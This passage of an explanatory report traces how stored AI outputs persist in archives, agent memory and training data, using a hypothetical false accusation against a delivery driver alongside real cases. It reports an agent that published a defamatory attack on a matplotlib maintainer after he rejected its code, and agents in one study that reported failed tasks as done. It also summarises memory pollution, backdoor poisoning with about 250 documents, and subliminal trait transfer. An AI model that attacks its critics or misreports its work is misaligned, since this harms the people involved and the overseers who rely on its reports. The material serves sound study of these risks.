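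The dispute was partly about Common Crawl's search tools, which can return "no captures" for a website. A publisher could easily take this to mean that its pages are gone. Skrenta replied that such a result reflects how Common Crawl builds its indexes, not what it stores. He may be right that nobody intended to deceive, but the publisher would still be wrong, because anyone who downloaded a whole archive file instead of looking up one address would presumably still get the pages.

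In April 2026 a trade group wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, urging it to honour their removal requests, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June a second group, Digital Content Next, wrote to demand that Common Crawl stop copying protected articles and remove those it already had. According to Search Engine Land, the group accused Common Crawl of telling some publishers that it was complying, then citing technical costs and delays that prevented full removal. Skrenta had already said that nobody at Common Crawl ever described removal as instant or complete.

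Common Crawl also publishes the legal opt-out requests it receives, so that people who use its data know which material the owners want excluded. The list includes the BBC and the Financial Times, and a single entry covers more than 900 news sites (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). A careful AI developer could use it to filter a whole newspaper out of its training data. The list would not help Hale, because he does not own the social network where Nair posted her caption. He may or may not have a legal claim of his own, but these procedures mainly serve website owners.

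Keeping pages out of archives can also make it harder to prove what they contained. According to Techdirt, more than 340 local news sites in the US now limit the Internet Archive's copying, partly because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. If one of those sites repeated the accusation against Hale and then quietly deleted the article, he might have no archived copy to prove it had been published.

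### Research datasets

Researchers also collect chats on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, gathered and released WildChat, a dataset of one million conversations with a ChatGPT-style service. Journalists classed 15% of a random sample of 458 WildChat queries as work or business (described in Willison, 2024), so a public collection of this kind can easily include text about customers and colleagues.

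The publisher of a dataset can withdraw a conversation by issuing a new version without it. This does not change the copies people have already downloaded, and those people may never learn that a new version exists. Similarly, deleting a public Discord message would not remove it from a copy that a researcher had already saved.

### One shared chat in four places

Suppose Nair pasted the shop's reply into ChatGPT in 2025, asked how to complain, and shared the chat with her brother after ticking the box that let search engines list it. The accusation against Hale could then have ended up in the same places as real ChatGPT chats did that year.

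| Place | What deletion there removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Share page on ChatGPT's site | The page that Nair's link opens | The chat in her account; the archived page; downloads |
| Google's index | The search result | The share page, for anyone with the link; the archived page; downloads |
| Wayback Machine | Public access to the archived page | Downloads made earlier; possibly the archive's own file |
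| A journalist's or researcher's dataset | That person's copy | Copies that other people made |

Hakan's program downloaded archived chats for about three days and saved more than 10,000. When Hakan tried to download the rest a few days later, the Wayback Machine returned error 403 for every request, which means the server denied access. Hakan concluded that the archive had removed the chats, but it may have blocked the pages without erasing them.

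The archive's change did not affect the files on Hakan's computer, and Hakan still had about 15,000 of them in December 2025 (Hakan, 2025, *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*). If the program had picked pages at random, Nair's chat would have had roughly a 15% chance of being in that collection. The Washington Post had also published an analysis of 47,000 shared chats, so Hakan's collection was not the only one.

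These numbers don't measure how many people read the copies. The worked example assumed that people would find the sentence in a public archive twice a year, and none of these discoveries shows whether the real figure is higher or lower. Among 100,000 chats, one about a late sofa could easily go unread for years. The main risk to Hale would be someone searching for his name, such as a prospective employer, and Google makes that easy. Removing the chat from Google's index would leave every copy of the page in place, but it might stop more people from reading the chat than deleting any of the downloaded files would.

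## Experiments in which later agents and models reuse stored outputs

So far, the harm from a stored copy has mostly depended on a person finding it, but software can also reuse the text. An agent may read an old output while working on a new task, which affects that task but doesn't change the model. A developer may also train a new model on the old output, which does change the model, usually by a tiny amount. Experiments suggest that one false sentence can do real damage when an agent reads it. Most of the effects that researchers have found from training took hundreds of texts or far more.

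### How an agent finds an old output

Suppose the furniture shop's agent still has its note about Priya Nair's sofa: "Late delivery, driver removed for theft, customer upset." A month later, another customer asks why his table is late. A typical memory system then works as follows:

1. It converts the customer's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. It compares this list with the embedding of every stored record. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
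3. It copies the few most similar records into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes a reply with both in view.
5. The system may save the question and the reply as a new record, which it can retrieve next time.

None of these steps checks whether a record is true. Because the system searches by topic, the note about Tom Hale would match almost any question about a late delivery, including deliveries by other drivers. The fifth step lets an error spread, since a reply that repeats the accusation becomes a second false record for the system to find.

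### Agents that copied their own earlier work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the reuse of stored outputs with three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each record in memory paired a past task with what the agent had done. The agents began with 100 to 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

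The team varied which new outputs the agents saved. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right. The driving agent got a task right if its path stayed close enough to the recorded one.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
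| Only correct outputs | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Only correct outputs, minus records that later proved unhelpful | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The hospital and driving agents did worse when they saved every output than when they saved none, and the third agent did almost the same either way. This is probably because the agents imitated what they retrieved. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The same pattern appeared with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Saving only correct outputs worked well, since imitation is useful when the old output was right.

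The team tested whether errors were spreading by letting the driving agent retrieve the same records with its old outputs replaced by the correct recorded paths. When the agent saved everything, or everything a language model approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened as the agent went on. When it saved only correct outputs, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own outputs than with the recorded paths. In another test, the team added random errors to the starting records, and performance dropped within 500 tasks.

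It helped further to delete any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results (last row of the table). But this rule depends on a reliable judge. When a language model did the judging, the rule cut the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it removed some good records. A simpler rule, which removed records that the hospital agent had not used recently, shrank that agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its score.

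The shop would struggle to save only correct outputs because it has no answer key, like the one Xiong and colleagues used, for checking whether a driver stole a sofa. Their experiments also mixed hundreds of errors together, so we can't tell from them what effect a single error has.

### Following one false statement

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in the memory of an assistant that runs on a 30-billion-parameter model and answers questions about long conversations that include pictures. In 133 cases, they rewrote stored records to give a plausible but false answer to a question the assistant had previously answered correctly. As a control, they only reordered the sentences in the same records.

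By the end of the conversation, 80% of the planted falsehoods were still in memory. The assistant then answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted an altered record as evidence. The team also asked the model to look for mistakes in its own memory, without telling it whether its answer was right, and it found none in two thirds of these cases.

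A false record did more damage than a missing one. When the team removed a fact instead of falsifying it, the assistant answered 28% of the questions wrongly, compared with 3% in the control. This is mildly encouraging for deletion, because a model with a gap in its memory can at least respond that the information is missing.

A planted falsehood raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record did. The shop should therefore be careful about the order in which it deletes records. If its agent can search old tickets, and staff delete the ticket with the apology but miss the agent's note, they remove the one record that could have corrected the note.

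Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, started from a wrong reply, which is closer to Hale's case. They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns each, inserted a wrong reply at the third turn and tracked it through the remaining 12. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models and kept only the conversations in which the memory system had saved the error, 125 for the first model and 120 for the second. One turn after the insertion, the error appeared in replies more often than in matching conversations without it, by 58 percentage points for the first model and 64 for the second. After 12 turns, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

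The error stayed in memory after it had stopped appearing in the replies, so a direct question could still elicit it. A system that kept rewriting its summary of the conversation gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange separately kept it.

The team also tried correcting the error shortly before the third turn after it occurred. Correcting the memory alone removed 70% of the error's later influence, correcting the conversation alone removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98%. By analogy, an apology to Nair would leave most of the problem in place unless someone also corrected the agent's note.

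A single error seems much more dangerous in one study than in the other, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Jiang and colleagues asked about the fact they had changed, whereas Xiao and colleagues let the conversation move to other topics. A customer who asks why a delivery is late is asking almost directly about the note.

In the earlier model of storage, m is the average number of further copies that each copy produces. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent repeats the accusation in 45% of the replies for which it retrieves a false note, and that the system saves every reply. If the agent retrieves each note twice, m is 0.9 and the copying eventually stops. If it retrieves each note three times, m is 1.35 and the copies keep multiplying until customers stop asking about late deliveries.

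People can also exploit this process. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that hostile text an agent came across online could enter its long-term memory through routine saving and affect its behaviour in a later session. If a shop's agent saves what customers write, its memory may likewise contain text that can't be trusted.

### Correct outputs that go out of date

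An old output can cause errors later even if it was correct when it was written. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on six recent models a kind of task they had done once before, but changed the tool they needed without telling them. In one test, a calendar service renamed its field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name used it again. The calendar accepted the request but saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

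When the tool's documentation was incomplete, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. One earlier success raised this to 100% if the tool had not changed and lowered it to 23% if it had. When the documentation was complete, experienced agents usually didn't look at it, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported the task as done.

In a related set of tests, the agents' success rate after the service changed fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Memory files and retrieved notes also misled the agents, though less than an earlier task in the same conversation did. Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Instructing them to check the saved result raised it to 91% but took more than twice the usual number of model calls.

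The services in this study were small and artificial, but the results are good evidence that imitation was not limited to the 2024 models. They also suggest that some memory experiments underestimate the problem. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step too and succeeded 88% of the time.

The shop's order notes could mislead an agent in the same way. The note "Driver off the route" was true on the morning Hale went to the dentist but may have been false by the next day. An agent that copied last week's explanation would give customers the wrong reason for today's delay.

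### Rules and summaries made from old outputs

Many agents also turn their records into general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error could return after someone deletes the rule that contained it. The agent follows a bad rule, the system stores a record of what the agent did, and the system later derives a new rule from that record. If the shop deleted the rule "a missing driver usually means theft" but kept fifty transcripts in which the agent had followed it, the system could infer the rule again.

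One study tested several memory designs with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds, agents that kept only records of past tasks succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average, and agents that kept only rules derived from them succeeded in 49.0%. The best design succeeded in 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote guidance for a task when it seemed useful and then discarded that guidance. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3 to 28 percentage points.

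The evidence that errors return through new rules is weaker. Rules descended from a suspect rule were usually more likely to be suspect, by up to 55 percentage points in one setting. But harder tasks could explain this, and the team does not report group sizes. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task.

The evidence against constant rewriting is clearer. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), one agent reached 43.2% accuracy when a model kept rewriting its memory, while another that kept the raw records reached 76.6%. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so small mistakes built up. Hale's note went wrong in the same way when a summary left out that the accusation came from the agent.

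These results conflict with the wish to store less, because raw records seem to make agents more accurate but contain far more about Hale and Nair than a one-line summary does. For some tasks, a shop may need neither. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) kept only standing instructions, descriptions of the data, tool settings and output requirements, and discarded the reasoning and tool logs. Their agent completed 12 of 12 trials, compared with 8 of 12 when it had the full history and none when it had no memory. The difference between 12 and 8 could be chance, but the selective memory needed only about half as much input text as the full history. These trials tested whether the agent followed a formatting specification, and a support agent would probably need to remember more.

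### From a chat or web page to a training set

The second mechanism begins when a developer collects text for training from users' chats or web pages. The developer usually extracts the text, filters out spam, removes duplicates and mixes the rest with text from other sources. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict this text piece by piece. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets so that it behaves as intended. Businesses can also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on their own text.

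During training, Nair's caption changes a model's parameters only slightly, as one of billions of sentences. The trained model doesn't look the caption up when it answers a question. If the caption has 25 tokens (words or parts of words), it makes up about one ten-billionth of a training set of 260 billion tokens. Whether such a small share can matter depends on the effect.

### Model collapse

One early worry was that models trained on other models' outputs would get steadily worse, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in a 2024 paper in Nature. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of this research, repeated training on self-generated data can make a model's output reflect the original data less faithfully.

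Suppose one human text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the successor has no other source of data, it never learns about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on to later models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers can avoid the problem by adding generated text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. The human texts about the disease in the example would then stay in every training set.

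Collapse in its original form therefore depends on a choice developers don't have to make. It also involves a loss of variety across a whole training set, so one false sentence about a delivery driver could not cause it.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining outputs and ask for its favourite animal. In some settings, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

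Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and the student to be built on the same pretrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Its experiments extracted the internal pattern associated with a trait in one model and tested whether the pattern helped that model predict text written under the influence of the trait. It helped more reliably when the same model had written the text than when a different model had.

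Later work has loosened this condition but not removed it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on the same one million number sequences, which a Qwen model instructed to love cats had written. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which training on ordinary language transferred traits between model families.

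Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is reliable. They generated 10,000 number sequences for each dataset and saw the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left the instructions out.

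One stored output could not plausibly produce this effect, since the students in these experiments learned from thousands of examples. The effect matters more to a company that fine-tunes a model on its agent's old replies. If the shop's agent had a habit of blaming drivers, and the shop trained the same base model on ten thousand of its replies, removing every reply that mentioned a driver might not remove the habit. This extrapolates to customer service from experiments in which models picked up animal preferences from random numbers, and it may not hold.

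### The 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how an attacker could create a backdoor in a model by planting documents in its pretraining data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or the training set.

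If each document had a thousand tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, an attack that required 250 documents in the smallest set would require about 10,800 in the largest.

This does not mean that one bad output can corrupt a model. An attacker's documents all link the same trigger to the same behaviour, whereas an agent's accidental mistake has no trigger and usually nothing else in the data to reinforce it. The result for 250 documents also doesn't imply that one document has a 250th of the effect, since one document may have no measurable effect.

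The study weakens the argument that a text is harmless because it makes up a tiny share of the training data. If the number of documents matters more than their share, an accusation that appears on several hundred web pages might influence even a very large model. This is uncertain, because Souly and colleagues tested backdoors rather than false claims about people. Software that removes exact duplicates would catch many reposts of Nair's caption, but probably not paraphrases of it.

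### Text about how AI systems behave

Some outputs reach training data because people find them interesting. Researchers publish transcripts of misbehaving models, journalists quote them, and crawlers collect both. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card, the safety report for its Claude 4 models, that published transcripts from research on AI misbehaviour had affected an early version of a model. These stored outputs seem to have influenced a later model in a way Anthropic did not intend.

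In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about bad behaviour made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about good behaviour lowered their scores for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend) from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

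Anthropic found something similar when training older Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report that training on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not help in separate audits.

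None of these experiments isolates the effect of a single transcript, but they give developers a reason to filter published transcripts of misbehaviour out of training data or balance them with other text. Taking the transcripts offline would probably be worse, because researchers use them to work out what went wrong.

### What one output could cause

The table compares how much text each kind of experiment used with what one accidental output could do. The last column is a judgement based on these experiments, because most of them did not test one output on its own.

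| Effect | Text involved in the experiments | Could one accidental output cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats a false statement | One wrong reply, or the records behind one answer | Yes, especially if no other record contradicts it |
| An agent copies an outdated action | One earlier task | Yes |
| An agent's performance declines as its memory grows | Hundreds of unchecked records | It could contribute, but probably not on its own |
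| A model acquires a backdoor | About 250 documents written for the purpose | Very unlikely |
| A model's behaviour shifts because of text about AI | Many added documents | Very unlikely |
| A student model picks up a hidden trait | Ten thousand to a million outputs | No |
| Models collapse | Generated text that replaces human text over several rounds of training | No |

For Hale, the agent's one-line note is therefore more urgent than the copy of Nair's caption in a training set. The shop can correct or delete the note in a minute, but it would also have to find any later records in which the agent repeated the accusation.

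The caption could still become more important if other people repeated the accusation. If a local newspaper reported it and two hundred websites rewrote the article, a developer could collect two hundred different documents calling Hale a thief. Deleting Nair's original post would not remove any of them.

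## Cases in which a single output stayed in circulation

A false claim can outlast its source if other texts repeat it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a clear example because no such technique exists, so any paper that describes using it contains an error.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have begun with a 1959 paper printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was in one column, level with "electron microscopy" in the other, and the software that converted the scanned page to text read straight across. A translation error may have produced the phrase again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real and common technique.

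By early 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages from the affected papers to complete. GPT-3 supplied the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. The team thought the phrase had most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl. One publisher retracted a paper and another corrected one, but neither step changes existing crawls or trained models.

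The phrase has probably done little harm, since a microscopist would recognise it as nonsense. It has even helped people find papers that nobody had checked properly.

### An invented court case

In 2023, two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a fake decision generated by ChatGPT. Avianca's lawyers could not find the case, so the judge ordered the two lawyers to produce a copy. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the answer was yes. They then filed the text of the decision, also generated by ChatGPT, which cited more cases that did not exist.

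The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. His ruling quotes the invented decision to explain what is wrong with it, which creates another copy. The brief and the decision also remain in the court's file. Someone who reads the whole file will understand what happened, but a program that extracts case names from old briefs might list the invented case as real.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court signed an order that relied on decisions that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025. The appeals court suspected that AI had written the citations but did not establish this. If the wife had not appealed, the order would have stayed in force, and the judge's signature would have made the citations look more reliable than they had in a lawyer's draft.

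### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose disk records Gruber and Hilgert studied. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project required that a human understand any new code, and because he had set this task aside for beginners.

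The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and that it presented invented details as facts.

Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post from the same day, lists what the agent did. The agent saved the attack in two file formats, published it on a website hosted by GitHub and linked to it from the closed request. The list ends with "Made it a permanent public record". GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so deleting the page would not have removed the text from the project's history. The second post also repeated the main accusations, so deleting only the first would have left them online.

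Some readers believed the attack. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's website. People who started from his account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to agree with the agent. These are his impressions, and people who comment may differ from those who only read.

The agent later posted an apology. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reports that the agent also deleted the attack, but Shambaugh writes that the attack stayed up after the apology. He is more likely to be right, since he was following the agent's activity closely and cited the attack still being up as evidence that nobody was supervising the agent.

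Shambaugh's main remedy was to publish his own account. He spent hours on it the same day and later judged that it had worked "for now". He already knew how such agents operated and had time to respond, so his success is weak evidence that someone like Tom Hale could do the same.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and denied ordering it or reading it beforehand. The operator claimed that when the agent reported the bad reactions, they told it only to "act more professional." Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. Activity data show that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the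 operator could have sent instructions at any time.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account. Like Hale, he had a reason to keep the text that harmed him. He wanted a public record of what had happened.

His larger worry was that an employer might one day ask a chatbot to assess him, and that it would find the attack and treat it as true. When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, safety filters often ended the conversation. Kim Bruning, a commenter on his blog, suggested that one of these refusals occurred because people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude stop responding. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of what a hiring assistant would conclude from a copy of the post without that string.

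### Invented quotations in the press coverage

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written, including a warning that false content "can become part of a persistent public record".

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs that collect text, so he guessed that a chatbot couldn't open the page and had made up the quotations. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* describes the different explanation the reporter later gave. He said he had a fever and tried to extract quotations from the blog with an AI tool, which refused because the post discussed harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and used it without checking it against the original.

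Ars Technica took the article down. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says this happened on the same Friday, while TheWrap says it happened two days later, when the site published its retraction. In the retraction, *Editor’s Note* (2026), Ars Technica acknowledges that an AI tool generated the quotations and that the source did not say them. The site also fired the reporter. According to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, people could still read an archived copy.

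When the site removed the article, some people took this to mean that the whole story about the agent was false. Shambaugh therefore asked the site to restore the full text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. A marked correction would have kept the false quotations online, but also told readers which parts of the article they could trust.

The invented quotations probably harmed him less than the attack did. They attributed to him opinions close to his own, and a publisher with a reputation to protect corrected them within days.

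### The AI comments on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some, the AI posed as a male rape survivor, a domestic violence shelter worker or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

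The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

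Many of the comments disappeared from the forum, but 404 Media had archived some of them, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit also allowed the moderators to release a larger archive, which *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses. It contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, so at least 168 comments, about one in ten, seem to be missing. Reddit may have removed some before anyone made the archive, since it told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

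The researchers' withdrawn draft also survived. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a copy that circulated through Retraction Watch and use it to explain how the comments were produced. For each post, the researchers' software generated 16 possible replies, had a language model rank them, and posted the top-ranked one. For 1,700 comments, that leaves about 25,500 replies that were never posted. The software used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for some of them, so copies may have passed through those companies' logs as well as the researchers' own files.

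Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to study what the accounts had written, and found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to experience. They also report that 46% referred to the identity of the person the account was answering, but this figure is probably too high, because their examples include general references to groups such as teenagers. The archive does not record which model wrote which comment, so nobody can use it to compare the models or trace a comment to a provider.

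Deleting the comments could not undo their effect on people who had already read them. A user who took advice from the invented shelter worker in December and never returned to the forum would probably have missed the announcement in April. If they had looked for the comment in May and found it gone, they might not have learned that it was fake. Labeling each comment would have informed later readers but left the invented stories of abuse on display.

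### The Air Canada screenshot

A saved output can also help the person it misled. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

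Moffatt took a screenshot, bought two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. After the airline refused, Moffatt emailed it the screenshot in February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. Updating the chatbot would protect future customers, but it could also make the error impossible to reproduce. Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer therefore mattered a great deal, and the airline could not delete it.

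The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Nearly all the harm came when Moffatt first read the reply and relied on it to book flights, and later readings of the reply helped to repair that harm. If Priya Nair's shop had promised her a refund in the same message that accused Hale, she would have had a similar reason to keep the message.

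### How defamation law treats lasting text

A false statement that damages someone's reputation can be defamatory once it reaches one person other than its subject. Lawyers call this publication, though the statement may be private. The agent's reply to Nair would count as publication even if she had deleted it immediately.

When text stays available for years, it can be unclear when the time limit for suing over it begins. In an English case from 1849, the Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a 17-year-old newspaper issue, and the court treated the sale as a new publication. Under that rule, a publisher could face a claim every time someone opened an old article in an online archive.

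Most US states have replaced this with the single-publication rule, under which the time limit for suing runs from the first publication of an edition or web page, however many people read it later. England and Wales adopted a version in 2013. The limit there is normally one year from the first publication to the public, even if the same publisher later repeats substantially the same statement in a similar way. The rule protects archives from endless claims, but the right to sue can expire before the harm occurs. If an employer finds an accusation in its eighth year online, the person it names may have lost the right to sue in the second year.

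A newspaper that repeats someone else's accusation makes its own publication, with its own time limit, and usually cannot defend itself by saying that it quoted the person accurately. In the US, a law called Section 230 generally protects people and websites that pass on text someone else wrote online. It probably covers a friend who reposts Nair's caption, but it is much less certain to cover a company whose own model generated the text.

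These rules are hard to apply to agents. If the shop leaves one accusation on a public page for years, the single-publication rule probably applies. But if the shop's agent reads the note in its memory and tells a new customer that Hale is a thief, it has made a new statement, and a court could well treat each such reply as a separate publication. Shambaugh had a more basic problem. At first nobody knew who ran the agent in his case, so he had no one to sue.

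In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered a false statement that had reached one user. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what Riehl already knew. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or the higher degree of fault that public figures must prove, and that he had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and its reasoning would be weaker in Nair's case because she had no documents to check the shop's reply against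 and Hale is not a public figure.

A search engine can show a false statement to many people. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI-written search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. It said customers had cancelled contracts as a result. If that is true, it has the kind of evidence of loss that Walters lacked. The customers may also have had no friend, court file or ticket at hand to check the claim against.

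ChatGPT gave the accusation against Walters to only one person. Because Walters sued, far more people have since read it in court documents and news reports. Nearly all of them learn at the same time that it was false, so each reading does much less harm. A lawsuit over an obscure output may still preserve it permanently in these records.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases using the parts of the harm formula. Its entries are judgements because no case has measurements for every part.

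| Output | Harm at first reading | Later readings | Harm per later reading | How long copies last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Negligible | Some, by people and models | Very small | Decades |
| Invented *Varghese* decision | Wasted court time | Frequent, as a warning | Small where readers see the ruling | No fixed limit |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Serious | Many in the first week, then unknown | Large without his reply, smaller with it | No fixed limit |
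| Ars Technica's quotations | Moderate | Probably few after removal | Small with the retraction | Archived copies, no fixed limit |
| Zurich comments | Deception of the people who replied | Mainly researchers and journalists | Small when labelled as AI | Archives, no fixed limit |
| Air Canada's reply | Cost of two full fares | A few, in the dispute | Beneficial to Moffatt | At least 15 months |
| ChatGPT's claim about Walters | Very small | Many, because of the lawsuit | Small with the correction | No fixed limit |

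Copies lasted a long time in nearly every case, but the harm varied widely. The harm seems to have depended more on whether readers saw a correction than on how old the copy was. The attack on Shambaugh was most damaging when people reached it directly, while thousands of law students can read about *Varghese* without anyone relying on it.

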